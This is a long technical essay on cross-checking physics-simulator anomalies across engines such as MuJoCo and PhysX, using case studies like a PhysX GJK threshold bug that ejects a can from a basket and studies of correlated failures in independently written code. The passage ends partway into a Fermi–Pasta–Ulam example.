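MuJoCo turns contact into a convex optimisation problem, which has a single best answer that a computer can find reliably. This requires softer rules. Overlaps disappear gradually, over a default time constant of 20 milliseconds, and sliding bodies hover at a height equal to the timestep times μ times the sliding speed. With a 2 ms step and μ = 0.5, a block sliding at 1 metre per second would float 1 mm above the floor. Le Lidec and colleagues note that the amount of softness in MuJoCo has no physical justification and serves to make the problem easier to solve. The more recent version of Drake in their survey solves a similar problem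 but sets the softness more physically.

Bullet and PhysX treat bodies as rigid. Their default solver, projected Gauss–Seidel, corrects the force at one contact while holding the others fixed, then moves to the next, and repeats this for a set number of passes. Any overlap that remains needs a separate correction. Bullet removes part of it at each step, using an error reduction parameter like the one in ODE. PhysX pushes the bodies apart within a single step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set.

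### Matching the experiment

For a fair replication, both engines need the same shapes, masses, inertias, centres of mass, friction, starting positions and timestep. Loading the same model into both may not match the shapes, because engines usually calculate collisions from a set of simple convex pieces and not from the surface on the screen. If the engines divide a basket into pieces differently, its collision shape will differ between the two experiments. Bullet also surrounds its shapes with a margin, typically a millimetre or so, which makes every overlap slightly deeper.

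Settings with the same name may not have the same effect in different engines. Drake and Bullet express contact stiffness in newtons per metre, while MuJoCo expresses it per kilogram. Friction coefficients have no units, but they may not transfer between engines either. For *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, researchers recorded 550 tosses of an acrylic cube onto a wooden table and searched for the settings that best reproduced them in each engine. The best friction coefficient was 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet, compared with 0.18 measured by tilting the real table until the cube slid. An agent may therefore be unable to match both the coefficients and the distance a test block slides, and it should report which one it matched.

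A replication that relies on default settings can fail for trivial reasons. Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018), in *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, had a robot arm push a cube across a table, and repeated the task in several engines with mostly default settings. The timestep was 0.1 ms in MuJoCo, 10 ms in PyBullet (the Python version of Bullet) and generally 50 ms in V-REP, a simulator that offers a choice of engines. In PyBullet the gripper passed over the cube without touching it, so that run provided no information about how cubes respond to a push. Different versions of Bullet also gave different results. Summed over three tasks, the arm's position error was almost three times as large in V-REP's versions as in PyBullet.

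Using the same timestep in both engines removes one difference, but each engine may still have a large timestep error. It is safer to convert any contact settings that depend on the timestep, refine the timestep in each engine until the results stop changing, and then compare those results.

### How often engines agree on ordinary objects

An agent needs to know how often engines disagree when nothing is wrong. In *RFW-W*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped 2,257 virtual household objects in PyBullet, MuJoCo, Isaac Sim (which runs PhysX) and a newer engine called Genesis. All four used the same collision shapes and physical properties, and a timestep of 10 ms.

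Each object fell 15 times, from three heights and in five orientations. A drop passed if the object moved sideways by no more than 5 cm (or a tenth of its size, if larger), turned by no more than 8 degrees and sank no more than 1 cm into its support. An object passed in a given engine if at least half of its drops did. A failure did not necessarily mean the simulation was wrong, since a real bottle that lands on its edge and tips over would fail too.

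All four engines gave the same label to 80.77% of the objects. This sounds high, but most objects failed everywhere, and engines that usually answer "fail" will often agree by luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the average agreement between pairs of engines, and C is the agreement expected if each engine assigned labels at random in the observed proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The six pairs of engines agreed on 89.5% of objects on average, and Weng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.481, which implies that C is about 79.7%. The engines' agreement therefore exceeded chance by 9.8 percentage points, slightly less than half of the 20.3 points possible.

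The figures for passes are more relevant to a simulated anomaly, which is also an uncommon result that first appears in one engine. The strictest engine passed only 7.75% of the objects, so all four cannot have passed more than that. They disagreed on 19.23%. Of the objects that passed in at least one engine, the share that passed in all four was therefore at most

7.75 / (7.75 + 19.23) = 29%

Rejecting every result that did not appear in all four engines would have discarded at least 71% of these passes, although no one had reason to think they were artifacts. The test's sharp cutoffs explain some of the disagreement, because an object that turns 7 degrees in one engine and 9 in another gets opposite labels. Agreement also varied between pairs of engines. Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two raters, was 0.741 for MuJoCo and Genesis but 0.331 for PyBullet and Isaac Sim.

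Comparisons replicated better than single outcomes did. Weng and colleagues replaced the estimated mass distribution of 31 objects with one that treated them as solid throughout. The share of drops that passed fell by 9.25 percentage points in MuJoCo, 9.25 in Genesis and 7.53 in Isaac Sim. The margins of error are wide, roughly 6 to 7 points either way, but the share fell in all three engines. An agent's finding is more likely to replicate if it is that solid objects settle less often than hollow ones than if it is that a particular mug falls over.

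### When engines agree and are wrong

In the experiment by Collins and colleagues, the real cube slid almost 10 cm and turned by less than one degree. MuJoCo and one version of Bullet moved it roughly the right distance but tipped it through 90 degrees. An agent that saw the cube tip in MuJoCo and repeated the run in that version of Bullet would have counted the replication as a success. Agreement between engines is therefore not enough to establish that a real object would behave the same way. The experiment cannot show that the two contact models share a fault, because the engines ran with mostly default settings and unequal timesteps.

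The cube tosses in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* are a better test of contact because each engine used the settings that suited it best. The table gives the average errors.

| Engine | Position error (% of cube width) | Rotation error (degrees) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drake | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| Bullet | 14.9 | 16.5 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 | 21.7 |

These errors are fairly small for such a violent motion. However, Drake and Bullet erred in the same direction, even though they calculate contact forces in different ways. Both made the cube bounce too little, and in some tosses the simulated cube slid instead of bouncing and came to rest on a different face from the real one. Timestep refinement would not have exposed these errors, because they came from what the contact models leave out. The researchers used 1,480 steps per second and found that more steps did not improve any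 engine's predictions.

All three engines did badly on a handful of tosses. The researchers could not find any property that clearly set these tosses apart, although many involved an edge or corner striking the table with friction. Both studies used versions of the engines that are now several years old, so the exact errors may have changed. Caution is still warranted, because two models that simplify the same physical process can make the same mistake.

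### A can that gains energy

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, traced an anomaly to a single constant in the source code. The anomaly occurred in RoboTwin, a benchmark that scores AI models on how well they control a two-armed robot simulated in PhysX. In one task, the robot puts a 10-gram can into a basket and lets go. In one run, the can went from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single 4 ms step, though no part of the robot was touching it.

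The can's kinetic energy had risen from 0.0002 joules to 2.4 joules, enough to throw it about 25 metres straight up without air resistance. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure by the model. Such an ejection occurred in 21 of the 23 runs in which a model called LingBot-VA failed the task, and in 16 of 22 failed runs of RoboTwin's own scripted demonstration.

PhysX's contact records suggest that the can was ejected because it suddenly overlapped the basket wall. PhysX listed no overlap one step before the can took off, but listed 27.5 mm during the step in which it did. The median overlap across 99 ejections in this task was 21.5 mm. An AI scientist looking for broken laws might instead report that thin-walled baskets create energy.

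To remove 21.5 mm of overlap within one 4 ms step, the bodies have to separate at

0.0215 m / 0.004 s = 5.4 m/s

which is close to the median jump in the can's velocity, 4.36 metres per second. By the same arithmetic, a step of 2 ms would require 10.8 metres per second and a step of 1 ms would require 21.5, so each halving of the step would quadruple the energy. Zhou and colleagues did not run this test. In practice a limit on the separation speed could cap the growth, and a different timestep might send the can along a path on which the overlap never appears. The formula also gives only the scale of the effect, since it predicts 6.9 metres per second for the run in which the can reached 22. But if the pattern held, timestep refinement would reject the anomaly in an unusual way. The surplus energy would grow without limit as the step shrank, and an agent that looked only for an effect that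 persists could misread this as confirmation.

### The same overlap in three engines

Zhou and colleagues then compared how different engines resolve such an overlap. They removed the robot and placed the can at rest in 300 random poses near the one recorded before the ejection. In 288 of these, the can overlapped the basket by at least 5 mm. PhysX and MuJoCo used the same 4 ms step, masses, inertias, centres of mass and collision pieces (22 for the can and 54 for the basket). The can counted as thrown if it reached 1 metre per second and moved at least 4 cm.

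| Engine and setting | Can thrown (% of poses) | Exit speed (m/s) | Time to remove the overlap (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhysX, benchmark settings | 91 | 8.77 | 2.6 |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90 | 6.86 | 3.3 |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90 | 16.78 | 1.4 |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 65 | 1.36 | 16.5 |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 0.1 m/s | 0 | 0.14 | 169 |
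| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5 | 0.56 | 38.6 |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42 | 1.99 | 10.6 |

Increasing the number of solver iterations, the usual remedy for an unfinished calculation, nearly doubled the exit speed. The solver was already doing what its settings required, and the extra iterations made it do so more completely. An agent that relied on this check alone would have seen the anomaly grow stronger.

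The result in MuJoCo depended heavily on the time constant, a setting that few users would think of as part of the experiment. With the default value, the can almost always stayed put, and the replication would have failed. At 8 ms, the shortest value that MuJoCo accepts for a 4 ms step, the can flew out in nearly half the poses. Someone who had shortened the time constant to make the basket more rigid might have concluded that the anomaly was real.

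Bullet showed the same sensitivity in a simpler test, in which the researchers pushed the can straight down into the floor of the basket. From a depth of 20 mm, the can left at 1.02 metres per second with Bullet's default settings and at 10.22 with the error reduction parameter raised to 0.8. With default settings, it left at 1.05 in MuJoCo and 4.20 in PhysX. From 10 mm the order was reversed, with speeds of 0.04 metres per second in PhysX, 0.24 in MuJoCo and 0.26 in Bullet. A replication using only a shallow overlap would have missed the violent response.

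### What a failed replication proves

If the two experiments match, a failed replication proves that the result depends on something the engines do not share. In the stress test, the engines differed in how they remove an overlap. The comparison does not show which engine is right. Neither was right in this case, because rigid bodies cannot overlap, so the equations of rigid contact do not specify what should happen to a can that starts inside a basket wall. MuJoCo's response is gentler, but it still sets a resting can in motion.

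To find out which engine is wrong, an agent needs a standard independent of both, such as a measurement, an exact solution or a limit that follows from the equations. Zhou and colleagues used such a limit in a separate set of 13 scenes with falling and colliding blocks. The scenes had no robot or other source of energy, so no block should move much faster than it would after falling freely from the highest point in the scene. They ran the scenes in PhysX, MuJoCo and Rigid IPC, a research simulator that guarantees no bodies intersect at the end of a step.

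In the scene where a heavy cube lands on a light one, PhysX shot the light cube out at 63 metres per second, 4.7 times the free-fall speed. No body exceeded 3.2 metres per second in the other two simulators. We can tell that PhysX was wrong because the cube's speed exceeded the energy limit, not because the other two simulators gave a different result. In another scene, the fastest block reached 18 metres per second in Rigid IPC but only 2.4 in MuJoCo and PhysX. All three speeds were within the free-fall limit, so this failed replication showed no sign of an energy error. The block probably slipped off its support in one simulator and stayed on it in the others. The timesteps also differed, at 10 ms in Rigid IPC and 2 ms in the other two.

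A replication can also fail because the experimenter copied the starting state incompletely. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the exact pose recorded one step before the 22-metre-per-second ejection, but even in PhysX it drifted off at only 0.23 metres per second. The copied state lacked information that PhysX had stored during earlier steps, which a record of the can's position and speed does not include.

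### Finding the cause by exact replay

The stress test started from real overlaps, so it could not explain why an overlap had appeared in the basket. To find out, Zhou and colleagues used exact replay. Their software, SimuGuard, records the commands sent to the simulated robot at every step. To repeat a run, it rebuilds the scene from the same random seed and applies the same commands from the beginning. The repeat matches the original bit for bit. Restoring a saved state mid-run would be quicker, but PhysX cannot fully restore its stored contact information, and the restored runs drifted from the originals by millimetres to centimetres.

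With an exact copy, the experimenter can change one setting and attribute any difference in the outcome to that change. But when the researchers limited the separation speed from the start of the run, the two failures without an ejection also became successes, so the setting must have affected something else. They therefore made each change only 0.1 seconds before the ejection and checked that everything up to that moment was identical. The table shows the results for the can task.

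| Setting changed | Failed runs that then succeeded | Median peak speed of the can (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact offset, 10 mm to 1 mm | 19 of 21 | 0.91 |
| Separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.72 |
| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.20 |

Limiting the separation speed would reduce ejections whether the overlap was real or false, so its success does not establish the cause. Reducing the contact offset is a more informative test. PhysX creates a contact between two shapes once the gap between them is smaller than the sum of their offsets, which is 20 mm in this benchmark. Shapes that really overlap have no gap, so a smaller offset should not affect them. But the ejections largely stopped, which suggests the overlap was false. The recorded positions confirmed this: in 35 runs that the researchers traced, the two pieces reported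 as overlapping were a median of 15 mm apart when the step began, and the can moved less than 1 mm during the step.

Zhou and colleagues then ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on the recorded positions. It returned the same false contacts, which let them follow the calculation line by line. PhysX finds the distance between two convex pieces with a standard algorithm, GJK, which builds small figures such as segments and triangles that close in on the nearest points. A triangle too thin to have a reliable direction would spoil the calculation, so the code discards it. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, discards a triangle if the square of twice its area is no more than 2⁻²³.

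That number is the machine epsilon of single precision. It measures rounding relative to 1, while the area of a triangle depends on the size of the objects and the units of length. A well-shaped right triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm falls below the threshold when measured in metres but would pass easily in centimetres. Small pieces of a thin basket wall produce many such triangles. After discarding one, the algorithm can stop early and return points that are not the nearest. The code may then select a face on the far side of the wall and count the gap plus the thickness of the wall as overlap. Storing positions with more digits would not have fixed this if the threshold had stayed the same.

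PhysX 5.4.0 lowers the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, so a right triangle of the same shape fails only if its equal sides are shorter than about 0.35 mm. With this threshold, the code returned none of the 20 false contacts the researchers had traced, and it still returned all four real contacts they tested, at the same depth. When they copied a different change from version 5.4.0 into the old code, the can's false contacts remained. Together, these results are strong evidence that the old threshold caused the false contacts.

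Zhou and colleagues used fresh runs to test the repair inside the full simulation, because exact replay could not. The threshold also affects ordinary contacts while the robot grips the can, so the repaired runs departed from the recordings long before the can reached the basket. In 60 scripted demonstrations of the can task, the number with an ejection fell from 18 to 1. Over five tasks with thin-walled containers, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs with the repaired engine, compared with 89 of 100 before the repair.

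Tests on a real robot gave the repair some further support. The researchers ranked five AI models by their success on the robot, and the correlation between that ranking and the simulated one rose from 0.40 with the released engine to 0.97 with the repaired one. However, the top four models each succeeded in 94 to 98 of 100 runs with the repaired engine, so chance could have decided their order. One of them, HyVLA, succeeded in 94 of these runs and then in 196 of 200 further runs (98%).

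### Faults that the repair leaves in place

The new threshold made no difference to the heavy cube that launched the light one, because the overlap in that scene was real. It also does not apply to the GPU version of PhysX, which has its own contact code. In another benchmark, RoboDojo, a test tube shot out of its rack at 2.6 metres per second after the GPU version reported a contact 13 mm deep. From the same saved state, the ordinary version detected no overlap, and the tube stayed below 0.6 metres per second. Switching versions was enough to expose the false contact, though Zhou and colleagues have not yet traced its cause.

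MuJoCo produces false contacts too. In a task from the benchmark LIBERO, it reported an overlap of 243 mm between a mug and part of a microwave oven, while its own distance function gave 1.4 mm. The mug left the gripper at 1.57 metres per second. In 700 runs on the two MuJoCo benchmarks they examined, the researchers found only seven ejections, none faster than 1.6 metres per second. MuJoCo removes overlaps gradually, which keeps the speeds low and so makes false contacts harder to notice.

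Other errors come from the scene rather than the engine. Of 2,000 starting states stored with LIBERO, 650 place objects inside the floor or a table, by as much as 37.7 mm. MuJoCo pushes these objects out at up to 1.83 metres per second before the robot has moved. They come to rest before the AI model takes control, and the success rate was about the same from these states (96.2%) as from the others (94.8%). But an agent that examined the first fraction of a second would see groceries jump from the floor on their own. If it copied the starting positions exactly into another engine, the groceries would still overlap the floor and would probably jump there too.

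## How independent are two engines, and which artifacts do they share?

Besides starting positions, two simulators may share an engine, collision library, contact equations, object models or analysis script. An artifact caused by a shared part can appear in both runs, so the value of a replication depends on what the runs have in common.

### Where separate simulators overlap

SAPIEN, a simulator for robots that handle household objects, and NVIDIA's Isaac Sim both use PhysX to compute motion. If they run the same version of PhysX, the false contact that launched a can out of its basket could occur in both. Product names are also becoming a less reliable guide to which engine is running. According to NVIDIA's *Newton Physics Backend*, Isaac Sim can now use an engine called Newton instead of PhysX, and Newton incorporates MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors. An experiment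 moved from MuJoCo to Isaac Sim might therefore still run on a version of MuJoCo.

Engines from different developers may still share components. MuJoCo long relied on libccd, an open-source library for collisions between convex shapes, and ODE can use it too. More often, developers write their own code for the same published algorithm. Genesis World's *RigidSolver* lists GJK, the distance algorithm behind the can's false contact, among the methods used by the engine Genesis. New code won't necessarily contain PhysX's faulty threshold, but every version of GJK must handle triangles that are too thin to use.

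Two engines that load the same objects can share any errors in them. When Weng and colleagues exported their household objects to two file formats, the masses matched the stored values to within 1.5 parts per million. But the stored masses were based on a language model's estimates of material and size, so a mug with the wrong stored mass would have had that mass in every engine. A shared analysis script poses the same risk. If it leaves rotation out of the kinetic energy, a spinning ball that lands and shoots forward will seem to gain energy in any engine.

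A shared formulation is harder to spot because the code may be entirely new. Genesis is a separate program from MuJoCo, but Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* explains that it handles contact "the way MuJoCo does". In simplified form, the engine chooses the accelerations a that minimise

½(a − a₀)ᵀM(a − a₀) + ½(Ja − r)ᵀD(Ja − r)

Here a₀ is the acceleration the bodies would have without contact, and M describes their masses. J converts accelerations into relative motion at the contacts, r is the motion that would gradually remove any overlap, and D sets the penalty for departing from r. Because the penalty is finite, the engine never enforces the contact rules exactly.

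MuJoCo's documentation says its main departure from standard contact models is that it drops strict complementarity, the rule that two bodies cannot push on each other while they move apart. This choice causes a small gap to open under sliding bodies in MuJoCo, so Genesis should produce one too. An agent that found levitating blocks in both engines could mistake this shared artifact for a replicated discovery.

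The shared formulation is also the most likely reason that MuJoCo and Genesis gave the same label to 94.2% of the objects that Weng and colleagues dropped, more than any other pair. All four engines used the same collision shapes and timestep, so those don't explain the difference between pairs. Bullet and PhysX also solve contacts in similar ways, yet PyBullet and Isaac Sim, which use them, had the lowest agreement beyond chance, so broad similarity is not enough. Genesis follows MuJoCo much more closely than Bullet follows PhysX, including in the parameters that set the softness of a contact.

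Weng and colleagues do not give a cause, and file formats could have contributed. Genesis can load MuJoCo's scene files. If both engines loaded the same files in this test, any conversion error would have affected both in the same way. Repeating the drops in Isaac Sim, first with PhysX and then with MuJoCo Warp, could help identify the cause. If the formulation is responsible, switching to MuJoCo Warp should bring Isaac Sim's results closer to MuJoCo's even though the imported objects stay the same.

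### Why adding engines stops helping

Suppose each engine passes 5% of artifacts, meaning that 5% of false anomalies from elsewhere recur in it. If the engines are independent, only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, recur in both of two engines. Now suppose that 2% of artifacts come from something all engines share and therefore always recur. For each engine still to pass 5% overall, it must pass about 3.06% of the other artifacts. The fraction that passes n engines is then

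0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306ⁿ

For two engines this is 2.09%, over eight times the figure for independent engines, and no number of engines brings it below 2%.

The effect on an agent's reports is larger than it may look. The last two columns of the table are based on the assumptions that one candidate anomaly in a hundred is real and that real anomalies always recur.

| Engines | Artifacts passing all, independent | Artifacts passing all, 2% shared | Surviving findings that are real, independent | Surviving findings that are real, 2% shared |
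| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.09% | 80% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.003% | 99% | 34% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 2.000% | Almost 100% | 34% |

When artifacts have shared causes, adding the third engine raises the proportion of real findings by only one percentage point. It may also reject some real effects, a possibility not included in the table. Replacing one of the first two engines with one that shares less with the other would help more.

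Engines can fail together even without a part in common, because some artifacts are easier than others for any engine to reproduce. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out the general result in 1985 for programs that fail on the same inputs. Applied to artifacts, let θ be the probability that a particular artifact passes a randomly chosen engine. The fraction that passes two separately built engines is the average of θ², which equals

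(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The 0.25% figure is therefore right only if every artifact is equally likely to pass. Very thin objects and very fast collisions cause problems in many engines, so this likelihood, θ, probably varies a great deal between artifacts.

### Programs written without contact

Engineers once hoped that programs developed separately would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of a program, and a voting rule selects the majority's output. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random cases and compared its outputs with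 those of another, heavily tested version.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Version 8 failed 323 times and version 20, from the other university, failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.3, but version 20 failed in all 323 cases where version 8 failed.

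A version counted as failing if any of its 241 output values was wrong, so two versions could fail together and still give different answers. A replication misleads only when the two wrong results are similar. The number of joint failures is therefore an upper limit on how often two of these programs could have confirmed each other's mistakes.

The shared mistakes came from ordinary reasoning. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing had already removed more of the unusual mistakes. The second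 explanation could also apply to an agent that runs several checks in sequence. If timestep refinement and higher precision remove most ordinary artifacts first, a larger share of those that remain when it tries the second engine will have causes common to both engines.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents writing the programs. They used the original instructions and accepted 48 programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

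Voting still cut the average number of failures by two-thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have removed more than 99.9% of the failures. The 115 joint failures expected under independence are spread over 1,128 pairs, and a group of three contains three pairs, so each group would have failed only about 0.3 times on average.

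An AI scientist may write its own second simulator, so it matters whether programs written by language models fail independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave 224 programming problems to twelve language models. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five programs, that share fell below 30%. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt. Asking the same model to rewrite a simulator in another language is therefore a weak form of replication.

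Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors in their experiment to weak points in the instructions, although Knight and Leveson thought that ambiguity caused none of the shared faults in theirs. An agent can reduce the risk of errors from unclear instructions by stating details such as whether it measures drop height from an object's centre or its base.

Separate development can also make programs disagree far more than their users expect. In *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, Hatton and Roberts (1994) compared commercial packages that turn seismic echoes into images of underground rock. Competing companies had developed them in secrecy, often from the same published formulas. In *The T-Experiments*, Hatton (1997) describes how nine packages processed the same data through 14 published algorithms. A 46-page document set every adjustable parameter. After the first stage, which only read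 and rescaled the data, the packages agreed to about 0.001%. After the last stage, the typical spread was around 100%, which is enough to put a 20-million-dollar oil well in the wrong place.

Hatton attributes the disagreement to software faults. The same package run on different computers had agreed to four significant figures in earlier work, while separately written packages agreed to one. Every discrepancy that the researchers and developers traced came from a fault and disappeared when the fault was corrected. The researchers had also written two independent versions of their own analysis software.

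The results fell into distinct groups, and no single package consistently disagreed with the rest. Two packages from the same group would have agreed even if both were wrong, while comparing packages from different groups could have led researchers to reject a real feature of the rock. If two programs differ on ordinary problems by more than the size of an anomaly, replication cannot show whether the anomaly is real.

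### A collision rule that creates energy

Even engines with no programming errors will agree on a false result if it follows from the equations they share. Le Lidec and colleagues describe the most common rule for bouncing, which goes back to Newton. A contact point leaves a surface at e times its arrival speed, where e is the restitution coefficient. Engines usually combine this rule with Coulomb friction, which limits the friction force to μ times the contact force. In 1984 the Stanford engineer Thomas Kane posed a puzzle in which the two rules together could give a double pendulum more energy after its end struck a rough floor than it had before.

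A falling rod shows the same problem. The rod is uniform, with a mass of 1 kg and a length of 2 metres, and is tilted at 45 degrees with its lower end on the right. It moves down at 1 metre per second and left at 0.6 metres per second without rotating, so its kinetic energy is 0.68 joules. The coefficient of restitution e is 0.9 and the coefficient of friction μ is 0.7. When the lower end hits the floor, the upward push starts to turn the rod, which drives that end to the right. Friction is strong enough to hold the end in place, so it finishes the impact with no sideways velocity and, by Newton's rule, an upward velocity of 0.9 metres per second.

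Let N be the upward impulse from the floor (force multiplied by time) and F the impulse to the right. The rod's mass, length and tilt give two equations for the changes in the end's velocity:

1.5N + 2.5F = 0.6 (sideways, from −0.6 to 0)

2.5N + 1.5F = 1.9 (upwards, from −1 to 0.9)

The solution is N = 0.9625 and F = −0.3375. The magnitude of F is 0.35 times N, so Coulomb's rule allows it. But the rod has 0.733 joules of kinetic energy after the impact, 8% more than before, even though a bounce with e below 1 should lose energy.

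In 1990 the Cambridge engineer William Stronge analysed such impacts by tracking their energy. Newton's rule can add energy when the contact point stops sliding or reverses direction during the impact. Here the rod's lower end slides left and then stops. While the contact is compressing, the upward force takes 0.161 joules from the rod, and friction takes another 0.039 while the end is still sliding. To produce the rebound speed given by Newton's rule, the upward force must then return 0.253 joules, which is 0.092 more than it took.

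Stronge instead defined restitution by energy, so that the upward force returns e² times the energy it absorbed during compression. For the rod, it returns 0.131 joules. The lower end leaves the floor at 0.65 metres per second instead of 0.9, and the rod loses 0.069 joules overall.

The extra energy under Newton's rule is a fault in the model, not a numerical artifact. Smaller timesteps and higher precision would reproduce the 8% figure, and so would any engine that applied the same two rules. MuJoCo produces bounces through springy contacts instead of a restitution coefficient, so a replication there could reveal the problem. But the agent can find it without a second engine by recording the work done at the contact, because a passive floor cannot return more energy than it absorbed.

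### Comparable or independent codes

When very different programs disagree, the result is hard to interpret, but making them alike removes the independence that made the comparison valuable. Guéguen (2023), in *Cosmology*, argues that comparisons of galaxy formation codes face this problem. Making the codes comparable often means giving them the same simplifications, which may distort all their predictions in the same way. Guéguen therefore considers such comparisons more useful for exploring how codes work than for certifying that a prediction is free of artifacts.

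The Aquila project gave several galaxy codes the same starting conditions but left each with its usual settings. The galaxies varied so widely that the researchers thought such simulations had little predictive power. The AGORA project made its codes as similar as possible and had them share a generator for starting conditions and an analysis platform. The comparison exposed errors in some codes, but an error in the shared tools could have affected all of them.

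Friction coefficients do not transfer reliably between physics engines. NVIDIA's *Solver Comparison* advises raising the coefficient when moving a task from PhysX to MuJoCo Warp. But if an agent raises it until a robot holds an object as firmly as in PhysX, the agent can no longer count the firm grip in MuJoCo Warp as an independent result.

The philosopher Helen Meskhidze replies to Guéguen that a comparison can be fair and informative if the question is narrow enough. Meskhidze worked with astrophysicists on a study of self-interacting dark matter, a hypothetical form whose particles scatter off one another. Scattering carries energy into the centre of a halo and can flatten its dense cusp. The team simulated one small halo, without gas or stars, in two codes, Gizmo and Arepo. Both codes determine at random whether nearby particles scatter, but Gizmo searches for neighbours within a set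 distance, while Arepo uses a set number of nearest particles.

The team used the same starting conditions, scattering strengths and plotting scripts for both codes, but kept each code's usual settings for choosing neighbours. The two codes' densities agreed to within 30% at every distance from the centre. This discrepancy was much smaller than the density differences between runs with scattering strengths of 1, 5 and 50 square centimetres per gram. The codes could therefore be used to distinguish those three strengths, but not strengths as close as 1 and 1.5.

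Meskhidze presents this as eliminative reasoning, which here rules out the difference between the two scattering methods. Meskhidze accepts that both codes might still share an artifact, but considers this unlikely because different people wrote the scattering modules and the codes calculate gravity differently. *Field-Level Comparison and Robustness Analysis of Cosmological N-Body Simulations* (Bayer, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) weakens the second reason, because it describes Gizmo as an extension of an older code called Gadget, and Arepo's gravity calculation as similar to Gadget's. The codes differ most in how they treat gas, which the comparison left out. The conclusion about scattering still holds, but the agreement is weaker evidence against errors in the gravity calculation.

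Le Lidec and colleagues made a similar trade when they rewrote the contact solvers of robotics engines on top of one shared library for motion and another for collisions. Any difference between the results must come from the contact model or its solver, but the comparison would not reveal an error in either library. After an ordinary replication fails, an agent could use this approach to find out why the two engines disagree.

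### Large comparisons that worked

Materials scientists have avoided much of the dilemma by agreeing on the equations and leaving the methods for solving them open. Density-functional theory calculates a material's energy from the distribution of its electrons. One term in the theory has no known exact form, so researchers choose an approximation. In 2016 Kurt Lejaeghere and colleagues compared 15 codes, in 40 variants, on crystals of 71 elements. They used the same approximation, called PBE, to calculate how each crystal's energy changes as it expands or contracts. The most recent variants produced almost identical curves even though they represent electrons in very different ways. Some older variants gave different results, mostly because they used outdated shortcuts for the inner electrons. A follow-up study led by Emanuele Bosoni compared 11 codes on 960 crystals.

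This worked because PBE defines one correct curve for each crystal, and every team could refine its own calculation until the curve stopped changing, so the codes could be compared without using the same numerical settings. Their agreement is strong evidence that they solve the PBE equations correctly, but it does not test PBE itself, which overestimates the distance between atoms in many crystals by about 1%. Another code using PBE would reproduce that error for the same reason that the rod gains energy in two engines.

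Galaxy simulations have no such exact target, but researchers can still compare codes to find the scales at which they agree. Bayer and colleagues ran seven codes from the same starting conditions, each with about 17 million dark matter particles. They compared standard statistics and also trained a neural network on 1,000 Gadget simulations to estimate two properties of the universe from a map of its matter. They then tested the network on maps from other codes.

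The network failed badly on maps from Ramses, which uses small grid cells in dense regions and larger ones elsewhere. These errors were larger than those from adding gas and stars. Changing the resolution within a single code also biased the estimates. Bayer and colleagues trace the failures to fine detail, particularly in the emptier regions and the thin filaments between them. After enough smoothing, the maps from different codes agreed statistically.

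An agent could apply this by smoothing its own results and checking whether the anomaly remains at scales where the codes normally agree. If the anomaly appears only at finer scales, agreement between two codes with similar grids is weak support. Counting how many codes agree would not help much. Five of the seven do not adapt their grids in this way, and one of those five, Gizmo, was developed from another, Gadget. A majority vote would therefore have gone against the two adaptive codes largely because fewer adaptive codes took part.

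## Do real discoveries survive the checks?

Most codes can agree on a result that the most accurate ones contradict, so strict checks may reject real discoveries along with artifacts. Researchers can look for such mistakes by applying the checks to surprising results that turned out to be real. Effects that were wrongly dismissed usually left no record, so the famous cases are a biased sample that can show how a check fails but can't be used to estimate how often.

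### A chain that returned to its starting state

In 1955 Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou simulated a row of 32 masses joined by springs that did not quite obey the usual linear law. In one version, the acceleration of mass i was

(xᵢ₊₁ − 2xᵢ + xᵢ₋₁) + α·[(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² − (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)²]

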